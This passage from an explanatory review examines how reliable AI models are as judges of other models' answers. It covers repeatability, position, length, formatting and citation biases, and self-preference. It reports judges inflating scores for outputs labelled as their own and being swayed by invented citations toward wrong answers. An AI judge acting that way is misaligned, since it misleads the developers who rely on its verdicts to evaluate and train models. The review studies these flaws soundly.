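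Harder items usually reduced position consistency. The average flip rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, though it fell for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To make the judges comparable, Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it very short for most of the models that normally reason before answering, so the results may understate how well those models judge in ordinary use.

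### Asking the same question fifty times

Norman and colleagues repeated each judgment three to five times at temperature 0, the least random setting. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used the default temperature of 1 and asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, including writing, coding and ethics.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict for that task. Most tasks were far more stable than this, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges. But each judge had eight tasks on which over 20% of its verdicts were in the minority, and on one task the figure reached 56%. (It can exceed half because a tie is a third possible verdict.)

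Yagubyan describes the average as roughly one verdict in seven changing on a rerun, but this understates how often verdicts change. If 20% of verdicts on a task go against the majority, two single runs will disagree 32% of the time, because either run can be the one that goes against the majority.

However, Yagubyan deliberately made this test hard by choosing pairs in which both answers were good. The judges gave them average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so the 13.6% includes some position bias and doesn't measure repeatability alone.

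At temperature 0, with ten runs per task, the minority share fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to technical variation in OpenAI's systems, such as rounding differences. If the order of the answers still varied in these runs, position bias could also have caused it. A judge that always picks the first answer would then choose each answer about half the time, and one task did split 50–50 at temperature 0.

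A single run gave the same winner as the 50-run majority 87% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and eleven to 95%. For the less stable half of the tasks, even 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%. These figures describe how many runs it takes to identify the winner the judge picks most often, which may still be the wrong one.

Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately, 50 times. The average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6. A single score of 9 for one answer and 8 for another is therefore weak evidence that the first is better. About 45% of the variation in scores was noise between runs. That share would be smaller for a set of answers ranging from poor to excellent, because the answers would differ more in quality.

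The prompt's wording and the choice of judge affected verdicts at least as much as chance did. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks, a kappa of 0.51.

### Replacing only the judge

When a company upgrades its judge, its products' scores may change even if the products haven't. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, from July 2026, examines this by giving the same answers to different judges. The judges were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

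Of the study's 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant change after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer often looks attractive, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release differed from its neighbour by more than 2.2 points.

Much larger models did not always do better. On PandaLM, a collection of everyday tasks, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched human preferences on 77% of pairs and the 1.7-billion-parameter version on 78%. When the comparison also included models from two other companies, a different model came first on each of the three sets of pairs.

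Position consistency improved more clearly. On LLMBar, the flip rate (the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped) fell from 32% for the smallest Qwen3 to between 12% and 15% for the MiniMax releases. Among the eight judges, the more accurate ones had lower flip rates. But the newest MiniMax release, M2.7, still had a flip rate of 14.7%. A user who replaces a judge can't assume that old and new scores are comparable, or that a newer model has no position bias.

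### How good are the human labels?

All the agreement figures treat people's verdicts as correct. Suppose each person picks the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two people will then agree on 68% of pairs ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), and a perfect judge will agree with either of them on only 80%. When a judge and a person disagree, we can't tell from the agreement rate which of them is wrong. A judge can also raise its agreement rate by making the same mistakes as people, for instance if both overrate answers with a confident tone.

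This matters more on some data sets than on others. The July study compared the best judge's kappa with the kappa between people. On PandaLM, after removing the pairs that most people called a tie, the best judge reached 0.75 and people reached 0.92, so the judge had clear room to improve. On a set of technical answers graded on a three-level scale, the best judge reached 0.62 and people only 0.56. Once a judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other, a further rise in agreement is hard to interpret.

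*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, from December 2025, proposes a test called SAGE that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, written by six models of very different ability in the easy version and by a single model in the hard version. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and SAGE measures how often the two verdicts contradict each other.

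Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the thirteen general-purpose models. It gave contradictory judgments on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, while GPT-5-Chat did so on 14% and 44%. A judge can therefore look dependable when it compares strong models with weak ones, but much less dependable when it picks the best of several similar answers. Judges do the second task when developers use them to train a model on its own best outputs.

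SAGE also counts how many of the 30 verdicts on a question (15 pairs, each judged in both orders) would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. If there is a correct ranking, the judge must have made at least that many mistakes. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.1 changes per question. Nearly all of these come from pairs where the judge contradicted itself when the order was swapped. There were 3.75 such pairs per question, and each requires at least one change.

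That count is only a minimum, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would need none of its verdicts changed. Across the thirteen models, SAGE's inconsistency scores still correlate strongly with error rates on two other, human-labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. So an inconsistent model is usually inaccurate too, but a good SAGE score doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

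The same study gave a sample of 50 questions to 20 graduate students, with different students seeing the two orders of each pair. Their verdicts contradicted each other for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures measure disagreement between people, while the models' figures measure how often a model contradicts itself, so the comparison doesn't show that people are less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, if educated readers disagree this often on hard pairs, one reader's verdict is a poor standard for evaluating a judge.

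### A hard case: research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build a better standard for judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question on which experts often disagree. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

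Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which the researcher had strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

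The 77% is an indirect estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from two different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures cover only pairs on which a researcher saw a large difference, and human agreement across all the proposals was much lower.

The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, and the worst matched about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% roughly half the time. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result was more than luck. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals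 one at a time.

Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also seem to have applied a different criterion from the researchers. The models and the researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but when both proposals responded to that question, the models' explanations relied on it in 42% of cases. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. On the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

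Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A model that studied a proposal for longer and noticed a flaw they had missed would score lower as a result. A low score on TASTE therefore shows that a model fails to predict experts' fairly quick judgments, which may differ from how the research would turn out.

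## Errors caused by order, length and style

Several features can influence a verdict without affecting quality. One is the order of the items, which mattered in the test with research proposals. Researchers call such an influence a bias when it is systematic.

### The survey's two groups of biases

Gu and colleagues sort biases into two groups. Task-agnostic biases can appear in any task, such as answering questions or writing summaries. Judgment-specific biases occur only in judging, or matter most there.

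| Bias | Group | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Task-agnostic | Treats answers differently because of a demographic group |
| Cultural | Task-agnostic | Gives low marks to expressions from unfamiliar cultures |
| Self-enhancement | Task-agnostic | Prefers its own answers |
| Position | Judgment-specific | Prefers the answer in a certain place |
| Compassion-fade | Judgment-specific | Gives higher marks to an answer labelled with a well-known model's name |
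| Style | Judgment-specific | Prefers a certain look or tone, such as text with emojis |
| Length | Judgment-specific | Prefers answers of a certain length, usually long ones |
| Concreteness | Judgment-specific | Prefers citations, figures and technical terms, whether or not they are correct |

Gu and colleagues expect better general-purpose models to reduce task-agnostic biases, but they think judgment-specific biases will need targeted work.

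The survey's division between judgment-specific and task-agnostic biases doesn't hold up well. Position bias is its classic example of a judgment-specific bias, but *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found a similar effect when models had to pick the correct answer from a long list. The survey classifies self-enhancement as task-agnostic, although a model can only prefer its own answers when it is comparing or grading answers.

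Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the newer and more capable models generally had less position bias, and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost none. But GPT-5.4 had more than the much older GPT-4o. Outsiders can't tell whether these improvements came from general progress or from training that targeted the bias.

For testing, it is more useful to sort biases by what the tester has to change: the order of the answers, the text of an answer, or the information the judge is given about the answer's author.

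### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers isolate a bias by changing one feature, keeping the content the same and counting how many verdicts change. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the best-known example of this design, CALM, to test six judges for twelve biases. Those judges are long outdated, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies nine of the twelve tests to newer ones, with CALM's data and measures.

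CALM covers most of the biases in the survey's table. It also tests whether a judge follows a reported majority, pays attention to irrelevant details, overlooks faulty reasoning behind a correct result, scores an answer differently when told the answer is a revision, or judges differently after reasoning step by step.

In most of the tests, a judge compares a better answer with a weaker one. It then sees the pair twice more, once unchanged and once with a single feature altered. To test for authority bias, for example, GPT-4 adds an invented book reference to the weaker answer. Ye and colleagues then compare the judge's repeatability with its robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration. The table shows the robustness rates of four of the judges.

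| Judge | Nothing changed | Order swapped | Fake citation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91% | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The effect of a fake citation has to be measured against how often a model changes its verdicts when nothing is different. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts after the fake citation and 14% without it, so the citation had almost no measurable effect. ChatGPT changed 34% of its verdicts after the citation and only 9% without it.

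The effect of length on a judge's ranking is hard to isolate. Gu and colleagues warn that lengthening a text can change its fluency and style even when it adds no information. For example, a tester might pad "The concert ended early because of rain" into "As many of those present will recall, the concert came to an early end, and the reason for this was rain". The facts are the same, but the second version is also clumsier and more formal, so if a judge prefers one of them, we can't be sure that length was the reason. Testers can instead compare answers that differ naturally in length, but those may also differ in quality.

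### Position bias

Changing the order avoids this problem because the texts stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges. The judges compared answers to general questions from MT-Bench and to software-development tasks from DevBench.

On MT-Bench, judges kept between 57% and 82% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Random variation explains little of this inconsistency. GPT-4o gave the same verdict almost every time it was given an identical prompt, but it changed 24% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

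The favoured position varied, even for a single judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no overall preference on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench. Other studies also differ on which position judges usually favour. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, found that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. In Yagubyan's tests, however, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found a preference for the first answer in every language and on every criterion, though its strength varied. On relevance, the judges picked whichever answer came first in both orders on 18% of pairs, and whichever came second on 3%. For naturalness, the figures were 13% and 9%.

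The layout of the prompt may explain some of these differences. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges then chose the better of two summaries, with the article placed either before or after them. Each pair was shown in both orders. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the most extreme results. Among pairs where it chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first position 52 times as often as the second when the article came first, and the second position 3.6 times as often as the first when the article came last.

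Padolsey found that replacing the labels "Response A" and "Response B" with "(A)" and "(B)", or slightly rewording the prompt, could shift a model's preference by five to ten percentage points. Saying that a model prefers the first answer therefore makes little sense without also describing the prompt.

Shi and colleagues found that position matters most when two answers are close in quality, while the length of the prompt makes little difference. They measured the quality gap between two models by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, counting ties and contradictory verdicts as half a win. The link between position and quality therefore follows partly from how the gap is calculated. If a judge contradicts itself on every pair when the order is swapped, both models get a win rate of 50% and the gap is zero, however different their answers are. In general, the gap can't exceed half the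 position consistency, which is the share of pairs where the judge gives the same verdict in both orders.

The easy and hard pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* provide better evidence for the same conclusion without relying on this measure.

Two summaries can be worded similarly and still differ in quality. Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries in a pair were almost equally similar whether or not the judge contradicted itself, with average similarity scores of 0.876 when it did and 0.868 when it didn't, out of a maximum of 1. They suggest that judges fall back on position when they see no clear difference in quality but still have to name a winner.

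### What happens in longer lists

Shi and colleagues also had four judges pick the best of three answers. They showed each set in three orders, so every answer appeared once in each position, and counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same answer all three times.

| Judge | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% |
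| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 34% |

Some of this decline comes from the stricter test, which requires three orders to agree instead of two. If a judge picks its usual favourite 86% of the time in any order, two orders will agree about 76% of the time and three about 64%. GPT-4o's drop from 76% to 68% needn't mean that it had more position bias with three answers. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same calculation gives 55%, far above the actual 34%, so the longer list seems to have made that judge worse.

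Ye and colleagues likewise found that robustness to reordering fell as they added answers, to below 50% for most judges with three or four.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* tested models on lists of up to 160 options. As the list grew, models increasingly chose options near the beginning, although the correct ones were spread evenly. The effect persisted when the early options had the highest numbers, so a preference for low numbers can't explain it. An agent asked to pick the best item from a long page of products or search results may therefore favor those near the top.

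The order of the items can also affect a complete ranking. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had models reorder lists of recommendations. Changing the initial order could change the models' scores, their preferences between pairs of items and the final ranking. Removing the average advantage of some positions wasn't enough to make the rankings consistent, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

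Scoring answers one at a time doesn't remove every effect of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined judges that score answers against a written rubric. Balancing the order within the rubric, instead of keeping it fixed, changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't always an error. When Zarei and colleagues let the models summarise without strict control of length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, though the winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. After the researchers had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer summary won 57% of the time. The 74% figure probably overstates the bias, because some of the extra words may have contained useful facts.

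*PRIMEAPE* compares judges' preference for longer answers with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11 percentage points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 10, while two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. When people called a tie but the judge named a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 69% of the time.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a separate paper from the one by Shi and colleagues), instead built pairs that should end in a tie. For the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A score of +0.40 could mean 70% against 30%, or 50% against 10% with the rest ties. Soumik measured the preference for formatted text over plain text in the same way.

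| Judge | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three judges clearly preferred longer answers. Claude's score, which Soumik reads as a preference for brevity, comes from a difference of six verdicts out of 50 and could easily be chance. The test was also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the copy meant to be padded came out shorter than the original.

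All five judges could tell when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut 25 detailed answers to about 40% of their length, every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

### Formatting, tone and citations

Soumik tested formatting by showing the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for one position can't explain the scores.

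The preference for markdown depended heavily on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version of every mathematics answer, but their scores for creative writing were only +0.25 and 0. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45.

Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow, so some of this preference may be justified. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges preferred it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. This suggests that most of the judges overvalue formatting, but with only 60 human verdicts, the 57% could be off by about 12 percentage points. The two people also agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

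Tone can also affect verdicts. Ye and colleagues rewrote answers to factual questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Judges kept only 65% to 80% of their verdicts, compared with at least 97% when the answers were unchanged. They generally preferred answers without emotional language. Lengthening the answers had a smaller effect, and judges kept 88% to 98% of their verdicts.

Concreteness bias can lead judges to reward wrong answers. In CALM, invented quotations and book references influenced judges more than invented web addresses did. Adding a citation also makes an answer longer, so a tester has to separate the effect of the citation from the effect of length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this by using only pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one.

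*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) makes the error easier to identify by adding invented citations and scholarly jargon to answers known to be wrong. Its formatting test compares professionally formatted wrong answers with correct ones in plain text. A judge that prefers the wrong answer in these tests has made a mistake, whatever one thinks of good presentation. Gu and colleagues warn that rewarding specific details without checking them also encourages models to make details up.

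### Why the 2026 studies disagree

Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about which bias matters most. Norman and colleagues found severe position bias in two judges and almost no length bias in any. Soumik found that formatting mattered far more than position. Zarei and colleagues found that length had the largest effect, followed by position when the lengths were nearly equal.

| Study | What the judges compared | Position | Length | Formatting |
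|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Real answers, ties allowed | Scores of 0.002 to 0.192 | Correlations below 0.011 | Not measured |
| Soumik | Pairs built to be equally good, ties allowed | Scores of at most 0.04 | Scores of −0.12 to +0.44 | Scores of +0.10 to +0.76 |
| Zarei and colleagues | Similar summaries, no ties | 24% to 53% of verdicts changed | Longer summary won 74%, or 57% with lengths controlled | Not measured |

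The choice of pairs explains most of the disagreement about position bias. Soumik tested for it by showing judges two identical texts and allowing a tie. A judge can notice that the texts are the same and call a tie, even if position would influence its choice between two different answers. When Soumik swapped the order of 400 real answer pairs from MT-Bench and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, the share of ties rose by 8 to 18 percentage points. Position bias on real answers was therefore not negligible, even for judges that scored 0.04 or less on identical texts.

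Differences between models explain much less. All five of Soumik's judges also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues, where Gemini 2.5 Flash has a position score of 0.125. How often GPT-4o-mini changed its verdicts depended heavily on the pairs it compared. Norman and colleagues found that it changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on the harder JudgeBench. In the tests by Zarei and colleagues, where it chose between similar summaries, it changed at least 24%.

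The two studies also define position bias differently, but this can't explain the gap. Norman and colleagues define it as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. Soumik subtracts the second answer's win rate from the first's, which gives a number twice as large if there are no ties. On Soumik's scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.125 would be 0.25, which would widen the gap.

The disagreement about length is harder to explain. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. Zarei and colleagues used nearly the same measure and found an average correlation of 0.25 before they controlled the lengths. The type of text may explain some of the disagreement, since one study used chat answers and the other used summaries.

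But the correlations that Norman and colleagues report are suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, yet the correlations for all 21 judges are below 0.011. The calculation may have cancelled out any effect of length, for instance by combining both orders without reversing the sign of the length difference. Until someone checks this, the result is weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

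Only Soumik measured formatting bias, so the studies don't disagree about it. Soumik's claim that formatting is the dominant bias depends on how much each test changed the texts. The formatting test compared full markdown with none, while the position test used identical texts. If every model on a leaderboard uses similar formatting, a judge's preference for bullet points would hardly affect the ranking, but a small difference in length still could.

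## How authorship labels and self-preference change verdicts

A verdict can also depend on who wrote an answer or on the author named in the prompt. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others, even when the prompt doesn't reveal which output is its own. A label effect is a change in the verdict caused by changing only the stated author.

Label effects are easier to measure than self-preference, because a tester can put different labels on the same text. To measure self-preference, a tester has to know whether the judge's own output was better than the alternative. Most of the disagreement about self-preference comes from the difficulty of determining this.

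### Self-recognition and familiar wording

An early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by people and the other models, and on average it preferred its own. GPT-4 also picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

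The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both models reached over 90% accuracy, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their recognition. Some of this rise may be a direct effect of the training, which taught the models to choose their own summary from a pair. They may have kept doing so when asked which summary was better. But even before training, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer a summary more when it was more confident that the summary was its own, with a Kendall's tau of 0.41 on one of the two sets of articles. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations don't prove that recognition causes the preference.

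Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models simply favour familiar wording. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each word of a text easy to predict, as it usually does with its own answers. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the familiar answer itself.

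This explanation has two gaps. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in the study, but OpenAI doesn't release the figures needed to calculate GPT-4's perplexity. And oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four models that strongly favored familiar wording, slightly underrated its own answers.

Later tests suggest that familiar wording is at most part of the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges comparing answers in different languages, found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which would explain 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the outputs that each judge found most familiar. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still scored 1.48 on coding tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. The coding score was 1.88 for outputs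 that the judges recognised as their own, so recognition seems to matter there too.

### Better answers and unsure judges

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Wataoka and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers measured bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52.

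A judge that never makes a mistake could score even higher on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and people choose the worse answer 10% of the time. People will then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of pairs, close to the 88% in the actual data. A perfect judge would agree with people on 99% of the pairs where they prefer GPT-4's answer, but on only 32% of the rest, because most of those are human mistakes. Its bias score would be 0.67.

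Tasks with a checkable answer avoid this problem. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. They found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better, as Chae, Kim and colleagues report in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three outside models to decide which answer was better.

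In the remaining cases, a judge picks its own answer although it is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many of these errors come from a lack of ability. A model that couldn't solve a mathematics problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. If it guesses at random, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time, and earlier studies would count that as self-preference.

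The researchers therefore added a control. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a correct one, then compares that correct answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. For open-ended tasks, they use a worse answer instead of a wrong one.

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Difference |
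|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62% | 43% | +19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 36% | 35% | 0 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the older method, leaving 10.4%. The control's share was so large partly because the older method counted every random choice of a wrong answer as self-preference. The remaining bias was not trivial for some judges, as the first two rows show, and larger models tended to have more of it. Roytburg and colleagues don't claim to know what causes it. Recognition, familiar wording or both could contribute, since a judge's own wrong answer will usually be more familiar to it than another model's.

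The control could also hide a preference for related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found signs that models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured one another. If a judge favours answers from related models, using one of those answers as the control will make its self-preference look smaller.

### Twenty models, in both directions

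Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked instead for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

Each of the twenty models then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they designated one answer as the target in each of a set of equally good pairs by other models and counted how often the judge chose the target both times.

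| Judge | Own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. A judge's bias can be near zero because its verdicts are inconsistent rather than fair. A judge that never changed its verdict after a swap would have a baseline of about 50%, so Llama 3.2 3B's baseline of 0.7% means that it contradicted itself on nearly every pair. Seven of the twenty models failed a basic test, which required them to find the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores were 2.5 or more points apart. Of the thirteen that passed,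 six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured others' answers, and three showed little bias.

The definition of "equally good" is the weak point, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit. When scores are this noisy, an answer from a generally strong model is probably a little better than a weak model's answer with the same score, so some strong models may have been right to prefer their own answers. This can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers scored well, usually chose other models' answers. Three human experts also grouped answers of similar quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs.

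Other studies don't all find this mixture of directions. Every judge in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* favoured itself.

### Removing the writing

Chae and colleagues tried to remove the effect of writing style by having ten models choose story elements instead of writing stories. They gave the models a list of 200 elements, each a single sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. The ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depend on each other, and whether the result would be worth telling.

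Every selection uses sentences from the same list, so its wording can't reveal who made it. But models differ in which elements they choose, and a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the first experiment, where judges saw no authorship labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own selections clearly lower. But nearly all judges gave Kimi K2.6's selections high scores, so its apparent self-preference could reflect good selections.

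Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are. They then compared the scores judges gave their own selections with the scores those estimates predicted. With all ten judges included, the actual scores were 0.18 points higher. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the difference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

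Those two judges gave nearly the same scores to everything, which can look like favouritism in this calculation. If other judges rate a model's selections poorly, the calculation predicts that the model will too, so a model that gives everything about 5.5 appears to favour its own selections.

A second analysis kept all ten judges but let the size of the bias differ between them. The average was again 0.18, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so the average could well be zero. The bias varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of a self-preference shared by all judges, but some may still favour or underrate themselves.

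Chae and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections should have seemed the most familiar. But Wataoka and colleagues measured how predictable the wording was, and every selection in this experiment drew on the same stock of sentences, so the result can't rule out an effect of familiar wording on ordinary answers.

### "Your own selection"

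The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally without labels. Each pair had one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. Each model had made only 30 selections, so some appeared in more than one pair. The prompt introduced each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", regardless of which model had made it.

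| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the average score by 0.43 points, and the actual source made almost no difference. On the individual criteria, the shift ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how much the elements depend on each other.

Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores under their own label and lower scores under the other one. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores under their own label but didn't reliably lower them under the other. GPT-5.5 didn't raise scores under its own label but lowered them by 0.34 points under "another language model". Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under the other model's.

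The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. On a ten-point scale, a label naming the judge as the author raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't raise every score. Relative to the length of the scale, the overall effect was less than a third as large as the one for story elements.

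This matters most for systems in which a model reviews and improves its own drafts, because the prompt often states whose draft it is.

### Named models and nationalities

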